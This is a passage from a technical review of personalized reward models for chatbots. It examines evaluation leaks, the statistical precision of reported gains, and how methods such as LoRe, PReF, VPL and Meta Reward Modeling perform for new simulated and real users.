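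Keeping all the pairs from one turn in the same split prevents this, and Eldagla and colleagues did so for Community Alignment. Splitting by whole conversations is safer, because later turns usually continue the same topic and their prompts can include the reply the user picked earlier.

Datasets can also show the same prompt to several people, as Community Alignment does for some prompts. If some of those people's choices are in the training data and others are in the test data, a trained model can memorize which reply was popular. This inflates its lead over a base model that wasn't trained on those choices. The gap between the shared and personalized models is less affected because both can memorize popular replies, although a personalized model with more parameters may memorize more.

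A second kind of leak comes from the software that prepares the data. If it writes chosen responses as plain text but leaves brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones, a model can identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Eldagla and colleagues found this fault in the code released by Bose and colleagues. Holding out users or prompts doesn't remove the leak, because the test pairs have the same difference in punctuation.

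Developers can easily check for this fault, and for pairs split within a turn, by randomly shuffling the ratings among the responses in each turn and then running the whole procedure, including the formatting. Since the shuffled ratings are meaningless, held-out accuracy should be about 50%, and a clearly higher figure indicates a leak. Shuffling after the formatting would miss the punctuation fault, because the punctuation would no longer match the new labels. Very high accuracy on the real ratings is also a warning sign. If people choose the response they lean towards only 80% or 90% of the time, a model that predicts 98% of their choices is almost certainly using information other than their preferences.

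Prompts can reveal who the user is. If Ana often mentions her parish, and her choices are in both the training and test data, even a shared model could learn her preferences in training and apply them when a test prompt mentions the parish. It would then be partly personalized, and the test would understate what personalization adds. Splitting the data by user, so that nobody appears in both sets, prevents this. The shared model might still predict from the word "parish" that a new user would welcome a religious reply, but that is legitimate because real customers' prompts contain such clues too. It is a problem only if the clue is an accident of how researchers collected the data.

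Verhoeven and colleagues studied what shared reward models memorize. They trained the same model on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each subset included either all or none of a person's choices, and each pair was in 20 subsets and left out of five. They measured memorization of a pair as the average probability the model gave the chosen response when trained on that pair, minus the average when it was not. A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.4. They then examined which properties of the pairs, responses and users predicted this score.

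In Community Alignment, user characteristics were the second-best predictor, after the strength of the preference. This was mainly because the models predicted the choices of people with at most a secondary education much less well when that group was held out. The group's English and choice of topics were not noticeably different, but almost all its members had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The models did not receive this information, so Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models inferred it from prompts and choices. The evidence is a correlation, and they did not identify which clue the models used. User characteristics mattered less in PRISM, where the best predictor was which of the 21 chatbots had written each response.

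The study did not test personalized models, so it gives no estimate of how much such shortcuts inflate the gain. But a model adapting to Ana could easily learn that she likes one chatbot's style, which would be of little use after the developer replaces that chatbot. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on groups of users or response models absent from training. With PRISM, a developer can also report results for the later turns separately, because both responses in those turns come from the same chatbot.

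### Percentage points, relative percentages and AUC

Papers report gains in different units, so the same result can look quite different. The table converts an increase in accuracy from 65% to 67% into these units.

| Unit | Size of the gain |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2 |
| Relative increase in accuracy | 3.1% (2/65) |
| Relative reduction in errors | 5.7% (2/35) |
| Increase in AUC | About 0.02 to 0.026, under the assumptions below |

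A relative increase multiplied by the shared model's accuracy gives the increase in points. A "3% improvement" can't be compared with results from other papers unless the paper reports that accuracy and specifies whether the figure is relative.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For preference pairs, the score can be the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, and a pair is positive if the user chose the first response. Unlike pairwise accuracy, AUC then depends on how confident the model is on different pairs.

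That means there is no exact conversion between them. If the model is equally confident on every pair, AUC equals accuracy. If the score differences follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of pair, then

AUC = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 65% corresponds to an AUC of 0.707, and 67% to 0.733. Some researchers may instead calculate AUC over single responses labeled good or bad. Such a figure compares scores across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't make comparable, and it can't be converted into pairwise accuracy.

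### The precision of a measured gain

Two models tested on the same pairs differ in accuracy only because of the pairs where one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose this happens on 10% of pairs, with the personalized model right on 5.5% and the shared model right on 4.5%. The gain is 1 point. If the pairs are independent and the gain is small, its standard error is approximately

√(share of pairs on which the models disagree / number of pairs).

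Eldagla and colleagues had 15,754 held-out pairs for PRISM. If the personalized and shared models disagreed on 10% of them, the standard error of the gain would be √(0.10/15,754), or 0.25 points, giving a 95% interval of about ±0.5 points. With 900 pairs, 15 from each of 60 people, and the same disagreement rate, the standard error would be about 1 point and the interval about ±2 points. A measured gain of 1 point would be clearly distinguishable from zero only in the larger test.

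The calculation requires knowing which pairs each model got right. A reader who has only the two accuracies, both around 65%, would have to treat them as results from separate sets of pairs. For 15,754 pairs, the standard error of the difference would then be 0.54 points, about twice as large as with the pair-by-pair results.

Pairs from the same person are not independent. If the model has misjudged Ana's taste, it will probably get many of her pairs wrong, so 15 pairs from her contain less information about the average gain than one pair from each of 15 people. When each user supplies k pairs, the standard error is about √(1 + (k − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the pairs were independent, where ρ is the correlation between the gains on two pairs from the same user. The table uses an illustrative ρ of 0.1, which, with 10% disagreement, would mean that users' true gains have a standard deviation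 of 10 points.

| Test data | Standard error if pairs are independent | Standard error if ρ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,754 pairs from 1,029 users | 0.25 points | 0.39 points |
| 15,754 pairs from 79 users | 0.25 points | 1.15 points |
| 900 pairs from 60 users | 1.05 points | 1.63 points |

Because the test's 15,754 pairs come from only 79 users, it is slightly less precise than the simple formula suggests for 900 pairs. For a claim about new customers, the relevant sample is the unseen users. The 1,029 people in the PRISM test were all seen users, so its precision doesn't apply to a test on a few dozen new users.

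A developer can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ by using a bootstrap. They draw users at random with replacement, keep all of each user's pairs together, recalculate the gain and repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these gains is the estimate. The bootstrap also accounts for the overlap between pairs from the same turn.

Repeating the training with different random seeds measures how much the results vary between training runs. Xu and colleagues report the standard deviation over five seeds, using the same seeds for every method. If the test users are the same in every run, that figure doesn't account for the chance of having picked unusual users. Variation between training runs can also matter. Romanova and colleagues trained one of their models twice with the same seed, and its accuracy changed from 74.5% to 73.5% because some of the computer's calculations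 were not exactly repeatable.

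## Fitting a new user from a few comparisons, tested on simulated users

Training a reward model from scratch typically takes thousands of choices, so a method that has only ten from a new user must learn mostly from other people. In 2025, three research groups proposed nearly the same approach. The model learns from seen users what sorts of things people care about, then uses the new user's choices to estimate only how much that person cares about each one.

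Bose and colleagues call their version LoRe, for low-rank reward modeling, and Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, PReF.

### Shared components and personal weights

All three replace the single score with several component scores, φ₁ to φₖ, which are the same for every user. Each user u has a short list of weights, and the reward is the weighted sum

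r(x, y, u) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + wₖφₖ(x, y).

The number of components, k, is the model's rank. The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a sparse table of users and items by assuming that a few underlying factors explain everyone's tastes. A chatbot can produce too many responses to give each one a column in a table, so a neural network calculates the component scores from the text.

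Suppose a model has two components that happen to track religious comfort and practical advice. Ana's weights on them are 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.8.

| | Religious comfort | Practical advice | Reward for Ana | Reward for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious reply | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Secular reply | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The component scores are the same for both users, but they rank the replies in opposite order. Ana's rewards for the two replies differ by 1.0, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that she picks the religious one. Ben's differ by 0.5 in the other direction, which gives a 62% chance that he picks the secular one.

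Nobody has to name the components or tell the model what they are. In the training stage, the developer adjusts the component scores and all the seen users' weights together, to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The developer then freezes the components. When a new user arrives, the weights are the only unknowns. For each of the user's choices, let d be the list of component scores of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The developer picks the weights that minimize

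Σ log(1 + e^(−w·d)),

where w·d is the weighted sum of the differences. This is logistic regression, one of the oldest methods in statistics. The loss is convex, meaning that it has no false low points where the fitting could get stuck. The training stage lacks this property because it multiplies two sets of unknowns.

We now treat Ana as a new user and, as in LoRe, require her two weights to be non-negative and add up to one. She first chooses the religious reply over the secular one, so d is (1.5, −1.0). The weights that best fit this choice alone are (1, 0), which count only religious comfort. On another prompt, she picks a reply that scores 0.5 lower on religious comfort and 1.5 higher on practical advice. The best weights move to about (0.64, 0.36), which are closer to her true weights of (0.8, 0.2) but still off by about 0.16 each. The fitted model gives her two choices probabilities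 of 64% and 56%.

Without a constraint, this fit would have no solution, because the weights (0.64, 0.36) are compatible with both choices and scaling them up always makes both more probable. PReF prevents this by penalizing the squared weights. Weights in PReF and in a reward-feature model can also be negative, so one component can serve both people who like religious language and people who dislike it, whereas LoRe needs a separate component for the dislike.

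PReF's training is also sensitive to its starting values, so Shenfeld and colleagues take them from a singular value decomposition of a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. The decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table. PReF also chooses which comparisons to show a new user, each time looking for a pair whose outcome it can predict least confidently from the answers so far. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. This reduction is possible only if the assistant can interrupt new users with prepared comparisons. An assistant that learns from whatever choices people happen to make will need more of them.

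The components have to come from training that distinguishes between users. Barreto and colleagues tested this by fitting only a new final layer on an ordinary shared model for each unseen user. With ten choices, accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 62.6% without any fitting. They conclude that features learned without regard to who was choosing don't capture how people differ. Another possible explanation is that the final layer has 1,024 weights per user, too many to determine from ten choices, whereas their own model has 32.

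### Methods that encode choices instead of fitting weights

Variational preference learning (VPL) skips the fitting step. A second neural network, the encoder, converts the user's past choices into a latent vector, a list of numbers summarizing the person's taste, which the reward model takes as input along with the prompt and response. During training, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for the vector, and the reward model receives a random draw from that distribution. This noise trains the reward model to give sensible rewards for vectors near those of the seen users, which should help when a new user's vector falls between them.

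Group Preference Optimization (GPO) uses meta-learning, which means training a model on many small learning problems so that it gets good at solving new ones. In each problem, a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, sees some of the choices made by one user or group as context and has to predict the rest. After training on thousands of these problems, the model can be given Ana's ten choices as context and asked to predict an eleventh, without any change to its parameters.

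VPL's practical attraction is speed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), it took 0.2 milliseconds to adapt to each user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe, PReF and another method that fits weights. A tenth of a second is unlikely to bother anyone waiting for a reply, but over a million users it adds up to more than a day of computing.

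The encoder may learn a poor mapping from choices to latent vectors, which a new user's data can't correct. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's accuracy for unseen users barely rose as they supplied more choices, because the latent vectors hardly changed. LoRe's accuracy kept rising. Shenfeld and colleagues also saw VPL plateau. After 5, 10 and 20 answers from each new user, VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, while PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%. These figures are labeled AUC in the paper's text but win rates in the table's caption, so they show the pattern but can't be converted into gains in accuracy.

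A third family of methods learns an embedding for each user, stored in a lookup table under the user's identifier. Training adjusts a user's row only when it processes one of that user's choices. A new user has no row, and although the developer could add one filled with random numbers, these would contain no information about the person and the reward model would respond to them arbitrarily. Writing an identifier such as "user 1041" into the prompt has the same problem, since the model's training data didn't pair that label with any choices.

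The developer can then either use a generic row, which amounts to using a shared model, or fit a new row to the user's choices while freezing everything else. LoRe also fits new users this way, and its weights for seen users are also rows in a lookup table. How hard the fitting is depends on how the model uses the row. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed components, as in LoRe, fitting a new row is a small logistic regression. When the row is an embedding that passes through many layers of a network, the loss may have many local minima, and a handful of choices may not be enough to identify a good one.

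Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. The most accurate for seen users on all three was a method that learns an embedding for each user and trains the model to predict each choice both with that embedding and with a generic one. It beat separate reward models trained for each user by up to 6%. They couldn't include it in their test on new users because it had no embeddings for them.

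### LoRe on PersonalLLM

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe with 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen users from PersonalLLM, in which each simulated user is a weighted mixture of ten reward models. Each seen user supplied 45 choices and each unseen user nine. Each choice was between the responses the user scored highest and lowest out of eight. The researchers tested on 1,000 new prompts and repeated the whole experiment 20 times with different random splits.

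LoRe's gain over the shared model in predicting unseen users' choices shrank as users became more alike, as one would expect. When users were very diverse, LoRe predicted 93.3% of choices correctly and the shared model 86.4%, a gain of 6.9 points. The gain was 6.4 points with moderately diverse users (93.6% against 87.2%) and 3.0 points with nearly uniform users (96.1% against 93.1%). The standard deviations across splits were around one point.

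The base model scored only 76.1% on the very diverse users, so measuring from it would have added 10.3 points to the gain.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because LoRe and the shared model both apply a linear formula to the same frozen embedding of 4,096 numbers. LoRe's formula for each user is a weighted sum of linear formulas, which is itself linear, so LoRe is no more flexible than the shared model in describing any one user. Its advantage has to come from using different formulas for different users, or from a difference in how well the two were trained.

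The label "nearly uniform" is misleading, because even these users depend mostly on one or two reward models. The sum of a user's squared weights measures how concentrated they are, and it equals 1 for a user who follows a single reward model and 0.1 for an equal mix of all ten. Under the distribution that Bose and colleagues describe, the average is 0.99 for the very diverse users and 0.55 for the nearly uniform ones. A population that truly agreed would presumably show a smaller gain than 3 points.

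The punctuation fault that Eldagla and colleagues found in LoRe's released code casts some doubt on these figures too, though it is not known whether it affected the PersonalLLM experiment. The punctuation would look the same for every user, so the shared model could have exploited it as well, and would have scored far above 86.4% if it had done so fully. That is evidence against a severe leak, but a milder one could still have helped LoRe more than the shared model. Rerunning the experiment with shuffled labels would show whether there was a leak.

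### A second test with a different result

A year later, Lee and colleagues tested several methods on the same dataset, at the same three levels of diversity. They trained all the parameters of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whereas Bose and colleagues had kept a larger model frozen. The table shows each method's gain for unseen users over the shared model in the same experiment, in percentage points. Both studies tested PAL, which describes each user as a blend of prototypes.

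| Method | 2025, very diverse | 2025, nearly uniform | 2026, very diverse | 2026, nearly uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | +6.9 | +3.0 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| VPL | +0.1 | −0.3 | −3.6 | −3.1 |
| PAL | +0.1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| PReF | not tested | not tested | −9.4 | −4.2 |
| Variational reward factorization | not tested | not tested | +4.6 | +1.8 |

In the later test, LoRe was less accurate than a shared model that ignored the user. This reversed the 2025 result, partly because the shared model improved, scoring 90.5% on very diverse users compared with 86.4% in 2025. LoRe also did worse, scoring 88.6% compared with 93.3%. The two experiments differ in the underlying model, the amount of training and probably many smaller settings, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

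PReF's results show why testing on seen users cannot replace testing on new ones. It scored 4.1 points above the shared model for very diverse users it had trained on (94.4% against 90.3%), but 9.4 points below it for new ones. Its components were evidently good enough to describe users this diverse, so the failure was in estimating new users' weights. The test also supplied a fixed set of past choices for each user, which would have prevented PReF from choosing its own questions.

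Lee and colleagues' own method, variational reward factorization, performs best (last row). It keeps the weighted sum of shared components but estimates the weights with an encoder and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. The encoder turns each past choice into a bell curve whose mean places the user in a space of tastes and whose variance is smaller when the choice is more informative. It then combines the curves, weighting each by one over its variance. If one choice suggests a position of 1.0 with variance 1 and another suggests 3.0 with variance 4, the combined estimate is 1.4, closer to the more informative choice, and the variance falls to 0.8.

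Each shared component also has a bell curve in this space. The closer a user's curve is to a component's in position and width, the larger the user's weight on that component. A new user with little data therefore gets weights that follow patterns common among earlier users, instead of extreme weights that happen to fit a few choices.

The training loss moves the predicted probability closer to 50% when the components disagree. Suppose a user puts half their weight on each of two components, one favouring the first response by 2 and the other favouring the second by 1. The average difference is 0.5, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to a 62% chance that the user prefers the first response. The variance of the differences is 2.25, so the method divides the average by √(1 + π × 2.25/8), or 1.37, which lowers the chance to 59%. For given weights, this adjustment can't change which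 response the model ranks higher. It affects pairwise accuracy only indirectly, by making the model learn less from pairs on which the components conflict.

When Lee and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, accuracy for very diverse unseen users fell from 95.1% to between 91.4% and 95.0%, still above the shared model's 90.5%. Accuracy fell most when they removed the term that keeps the components distinct and when they replaced the rule that ties users' curves to the components' curves.

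In each of these experiments, the experimenters' own method did best. Researchers know how to tune their own method and usually run the others with published settings, as Bose and colleagues did for VPL and PAL. The rankings of the other methods also varied between experiments. VPL did far better than PAL in the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues but worse in the one by Lee and colleagues. The gains of 4.6 and 6.9 points are good evidence that a well-tuned method can help with simulated users like these, but a developer who uses one of the other methods with default settings may well get worse results than with the shared model.

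### Rule-based and role-played users

To control the disagreement between users, Barreto and colleagues simulated them. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length, share of adverbs and proportion of letters that are vowels. Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each feature, which makes 8,192 possible users, and always picks the response with the higher total score across the features. In the standard setup, a user has a 70% chance of liking each feature. The researchers trained the model on 60 users and tested it on 500 others. The model had no access to the 13 features and learned its own 32 components from the text.

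The shared model scored 62.6%. The table sets the reward-feature model against that figure.

| Choices by each unseen user | Accuracy | Gain over the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | −7.8 points |
| 3 | 57.5% | −5.1 points |
| 5 | 58.9% | −3.7 points |
| 10 | 70.5% | +8.0 points |
| 30 | 76.6% | +14.0 points |
| 90 | 79.0% | +16.4 points |

With five choices or fewer, personalization made predictions worse. Barreto and colleagues explain that many combinations of likes and dislikes are compatible with so few choices. A perfectly informative choice would halve the number of possible users, so five choices would leave 256 of the 8,192, and ten would leave eight. The jump between five and ten choices is still surprisingly abrupt. The result for 30 choices has a wide margin of error, about 8 points either way.

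A developer could in principle avoid these losses by starting each new user's weights at the average of the seen users' weights and penalizing departures from that average. A user with one choice would then get predictions close to the shared model's, and the predictions would become more personal as the user made more choices.

Barreto and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted sum with more flexible networks, which scored 52% to 55% with ten choices and no more than 57% with a hundred. Two chatbots from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than guessing when given ten past choices in their prompt. A preference for vowels is an odd thing to infer from examples, so this result may not carry over to people's real tastes or to current models.

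Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to play the users. In their first dataset, each user has two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs, such as preferring long or short answers. This gives 84 distinct users, with 100 choices each. Their second dataset, also named PRISM, takes its prompts and responses from the original PRISM dataset, but a language model playing the participants generated the preferences. The researchers did this because PReF needs many people to judge the same pair of responses, and the original has only one person per prompt. The simulated version has 50 users' preferences for each prompt. The results therefore measure how well PReF predicts preferences simulated by language models.

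On both datasets, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than the shared model's when new users had given fewer than ten answers. If these are percentage points and the shared model's AUC was 0.70, a rise to 0.80 would correspond to accuracy rising from about 64% to 72%, under the bell-curve assumption described earlier. Five answers were enough to beat the shared model, while the smallest number that helped Barreto and colleagues' users was ten. Shenfeld and colleagues chose their questions to be informative, and users with two traits are easier to identify than users with thirteen.

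They also compared PReF with instructions that PRISM participants had written for their ideal chatbot. A language model judge preferred responses based on those instructions to unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, and preferred responses guided by PReF to unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five answers. PReF had an advantage because it learned from a language model's simulation of each participant and a language model also judged the results, whereas the instructions came from the real participants.

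### New users with 30 or more choices

Dong and colleagues tested GPO on new users in PersonalLLM with 30, 100 or 300 pairs each. Their upper bound was the accuracy of a separate reward model trained on a user's complete data, about 100,000 pairs. GPO came close to this bound within the range they tested and clearly beat two simpler approaches. One was to borrow the reward model of the seen user with the most similar choices, which was only slightly better than using the shared model. The other was to continue training the shared model on the new user's pairs.

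Borrowing should have worked well if new users closely resembled one of the seen users, so its weak result suggests that they did not. GPO can combine evidence from several seen users, as can a weighted sum of components.

However, GPO failed to learn the preferences of even seen users on P-SOUPS, where the simulated users disagree about nearly everything, and more training data didn't help. Thirty pairs is also more than the median PRISM participant could provide, since they made only 19 choices and some of those would have to be kept for testing.

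### Why simulated users favour personalization

The most important reason these results may not hold for real users is that the simulated users' tastes take the form the models assume. PersonalLLM and Barreto and colleagues both define a user's reward as a weighted sum, and LoRe and the reward-feature model fit that same form. The experiments show that the methods can recover the weights from limited data, but they don't show that real tastes take this form.

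New simulated users also tend to have the same preferences as users seen in training. The very diverse users in PersonalLLM each follow one of ten reward models almost exactly, so about 100 of the 1,000 seen users follow each model, and together they supply about 4,500 choices. An unseen user follows one of the same ten models, and that user's nine choices are needed only to identify which one. Real new users may have preferences that nobody in the training data had.

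Barreto and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments that used reward models as users. They trained on all but one of these users, then used 50 choices to adapt to the one left out. The reward-feature model matched or beat the shared model in most cases. This is better evidence of adapting to an unfamiliar taste, but they had removed the pairs with little disagreement from these experiments.

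They argue that these simulated users may understate the benefit of personalization. Each reward model learned from many people's choices, so it reflects an average taste, and individuals probably differ more than these averages do. The choice of pairs in LoRe's experiment also worked against personalization, because the response one user ranks best of eight is seldom the one another ranks worst. This helps explain why the shared model did so well.

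Simulated users' perfect consistency has the opposite effect, making the measured gain larger than it would be if people sometimes chose the response they liked less. If people pick the response they lean towards with probability q, and a model identifies that response on a share a of the pairs, its measured accuracy is (1 − q) + a(2q − 1). With q at 0.8, the value suggested by the small study of repeated choices, LoRe's accuracy would fall from 93.3% to 76.0% and the shared model's from 86.4% to 71.8%, reducing the gain from 6.9 points to 4.1. The gain of 8.0 points for reward-feature models with ten choices would fall to 4.8.

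That calculation applies the inconsistency only to the test pairs, but real users would be just as inconsistent in the choices used for adaptation. They would pick the response they like less in about two of nine choices, and the model would fit their weights to those choices too.

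## Measured gains for real people from a few comparisons

The largest published gain for real people who weren't in the training data is 10 percentage points. It comes from LoRe, which fits each new user's weights on shared reward components. Other researchers who ran LoRe on real people's choices found either losses or gains below 1 point, and one group found serious errors in LoRe's released code. The best gains in these later tests are around 1 point.

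### LoRe's published results

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on two datasets of real choices. For the Reddit summaries, they trained the shared parts on 20 labelers and adapted to 20 unseen ones, using 50 choices from each. For PRISM, they trained on 643 users and adapted to 643 unseen ones, using about four choices from each. They repeated each experiment with 20 random splits. The table gives the accuracies for unseen users.

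| Model | Summaries, 100 pairs per seen user | Summaries, 150 pairs per seen user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Shared model | 60.0% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 62.1% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 66.2% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| LoRe's gain over the shared model | +6.2 points | +2.4 points | +10.0 points |

On the summaries, LoRe's gain over the shared model fell from 6.2 to 2.4 points when each seen labeler supplied 150 pairs instead of 100. The extra data improved the shared model by 4.3 points and LoRe by only 0.5. VPL and PAL beat the shared model with 100 pairs per labeler but lost to it with 150.

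A jump of 4.3 points is large for 50% more data. When Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on these summaries, doubling the data added about 1.1 points, so 50% more would have added about 0.6. They trained every layer of their models, not just the final one, so the same rate may not apply here. But the jump suggests that the first shared model was poorly fitted. It had 4,096 weights and only 2,000 training pairs, so its accuracy would have depended heavily on when training stopped and on any penalty for large weights.

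The PRISM result is harder to believe because four choices reveal little about a person's taste, and PRISM participants are not perfectly consistent. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who were perfectly consistent, but fitting those users' weights from five choices still made predictions 3.7 points worse than a shared model's. On PRISM, VPL and PAL also scored 2 to 3 points below the shared model, while LoRe scored 71.0% for both seen and unseen users.

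Part of the gain comes from a weak baseline. Four other groups have trained shared models on PRISM, with accuracies from 63% to 65%, compared with 61.0% for the shared model here. Against those models, LoRe's 71.0% would be a gain of 6 to 8 points. The groups split the data differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the weak baseline accounts for less than half of the gain.

### A second test on the same datasets

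*One Adapts to Any* repeats the comparison on the same datasets, with the same number of users and 20 new random splits. Its shared model scored 67.8% and 68.2% on the summaries and 64.2% on PRISM, higher than the 2025 shared model in every experiment. The table compares the two studies' gains for unseen users, in percentage points.

| Method | Summaries (100 pairs), 2025 | Summaries (100 pairs), 2026 | Summaries (150 pairs), 2025 | Summaries (150 pairs), 2026 | PRISM, 2025 | PRISM, 2026 |
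|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | +6.2 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +10.0 | −1.1 |
| VPL | +2.1 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| PAL | +4.9 | −1.9 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| GPO | not tested | +0.2 | not tested | +0.4 | not tested | 0.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | +1.2 | not tested | +1.3 | not tested | +0.7 |

LoRe's accuracy on the summaries was 2 points higher than in the 2025 study, but its gain shrank because the shared model improved by more. On PRISM, LoRe's own accuracy fell from 71.0% to 63.1%, which a better shared model can't explain.

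The last row is Meta Reward Modeling, the method that *One Adapts to Any* proposes. Like LoRe, it gives each user a weighted sum of shared components, here only two. For a new user, LoRe searches for the weights that best fit the user's choices, which can produce extreme weights when there are few choices. Meta Reward Modeling instead learns good starting weights and adjusts them slightly for each new user.

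To train the model, the developer splits each seen user's choices into a small set for adaptation and a larger one for checking. The developer adjusts the common starting weights by one step to better fit the adaptation choices, then measures the adjusted weights' loss on the checking choices. The developer changes the starting weights and components to reduce that loss. After many rounds, a single step from the starting weights tends to help.

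LoRe's best fit to Ana's first choice was the weights (1, 0), which leave out practical advice entirely. By contrast, one step of size 0.1 from a starting point of (0.5, 0.5) gives about (0.57, 0.46). This raises the predicted chance that Ana prefers the religious reply only from 56% to 60%, so one misleading choice would do little harm.

Training also gives extra weight to the users whose choices the model predicts worst. Removing this emphasis lowered accuracy for unseen PRISM users from 64.9% to 64.5%, 0.3 points above the shared model. A developer could apply the same emphasis when training a shared model, so some of the 0.7-point gain may not come from adapting to individuals. Scoring unseen users with the starting weights alone would separate the two effects. Without the learned starting weights, accuracy fell to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's.

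The table above uses embeddings from the older base model for every method. The study's best PRISM accuracy, 65.2%, uses embeddings from a newer base model, which is itself more accurate. The reported "1.1%" improvement on PRISM is a relative increase over the best competing method, or 0.7 percentage points. Accuracies varied by about half a point between splits, and the 20 splits are not independent tests because they reused the same 1,287 people.

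*One Adapts to Any* also presents its method as helping the users whom other models serve worst. On PRISM, average accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of unseen users was 37.9% with the learned starting weights and 36.1% without them. Chance alone could put both figures below the 50% expected from guessing, so they are not good evidence that these users have unusual tastes. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and about ten test pairs (roughly half of what a typical PRISM participant supplied), the bottom tenth would still average about 37%.

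Fitting a separate model to each person's choices, using nothing learned from other people, seems to work worse still. *EXACT* (2026), which proposes a different way to personalize chatbots, includes a test of this approach on ten PRISM users with about 20 pairs each. Average accuracy was 54.8%, 58.9% or 49.6%, depending on the underlying language model, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ten users are too few for a precise estimate, and calculating a gain would require testing a shared model on the same people.

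### The errors in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's public code and found that the punctuation fault described earlier was a likely reason for LoRe's high accuracy on PRISM. The fault let a model identify the chosen response in every pair, including the pairs held out for testing.

Held-out accuracy was about 98% with this fault, a difference in punctuation between the two responses. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the base model. The fault had also made LoRe's components nearly identical, because each one had learned to detect the punctuation.

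They corrected two other errors in LoRe's code. In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns, there was no rejected response, and the code had used an empty pair of brackets as one. It had also loaded a column of numbers from an internal layer of the base model instead of the final layer, which converts an embedding into a score. If the published experiments did the same, their base model accuracies are wrong too. That could explain why the base model scored 57.3% on the summaries in the LoRe paper but 62.6% in *One Adapts to Any*, even though neither group had trained it on those summaries.

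It is unclear how these errors produced the published 71.0%, which matches neither the 98% nor the 59%. The shared model should also have been able to exploit the punctuation, yet it scored only 61.0%. Perhaps the published experiments used another version of the code, or training ended before either model had fully learned the shortcut. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence with LoRe's developers as evidence that the formatting fault affected the published accuracies. Readers can't check that correspondence, and the short account of it doesn't explain how the fault could have raised LoRe's accuracy so much more than the shared model's.

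*One Adapts to Any* also makes the 71.0% look doubtful, since LoRe scored 63.1% in its separate test on the same number of PRISM users. A developer shouldn't rely on the 10-point gain unless someone reproduces it with correctly formatted data. The gains on the summaries are also uncertain, because Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, and the much smaller gains in the 2026 study could result from its stronger shared model alone.

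### Separating shared preferences from individual ones

Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether any individual preferences remained once the errors were gone. LoRe's weights mix what a user shares with everyone else and what is particular to that user. Their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, separates the two by writing each user's weights as a population term w̄ plus a per-user term δ_u, as described earlier.

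In the earlier example, Ana's weights on religious comfort and practical advice were 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben's were 0.2 and 0.8. If w̄ is (0.5, 0.5), Ana's per-user term is (+0.3, −0.3) and Ben's is (−0.3, +0.3). The population term alone scores the religious reply 0.25 higher than the secular one. Ana's per-user term increases that lead by 0.75, to 1.0. Ben's reduces it by 0.75, which puts the secular reply ahead by 0.5.

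The training loss includes a penalty on the size of each part:

average log loss + λ_pop‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × average of ‖Vδ_u‖²,

where V holds the shared components and ‖·‖² is a squared length. A large λ_δ keeps users close to the population unless their choices give strong evidence of a difference. For a new user, the developer freezes V and w̄ and fits only δ_u. This should protect people who have made few choices, because a per-user term of zero gives exactly the shared model's predictions.

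The test on new users used Community Alignment, which has far more choices per person than PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues trained the model's shared parts on 140 people and adapted the model to 60 others. For these 60, the base model scored 63.8% and the population term alone scored 66.6%. The table shows the scores after adding a per-user term, with averages and standard deviations over three runs.

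| Choices by each unseen user | Accuracy after adaptation | Gain over the population term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Adaptation didn't improve the average at any number of choices. With five or ten, the per-user term apparently fitted noise in the choices, despite the penalty. The drop was smaller with 25 or 50. Comparing the adapted model only with the base model would have shown an improvement of 1.6 to 2.5 points, all of it due to the population term.

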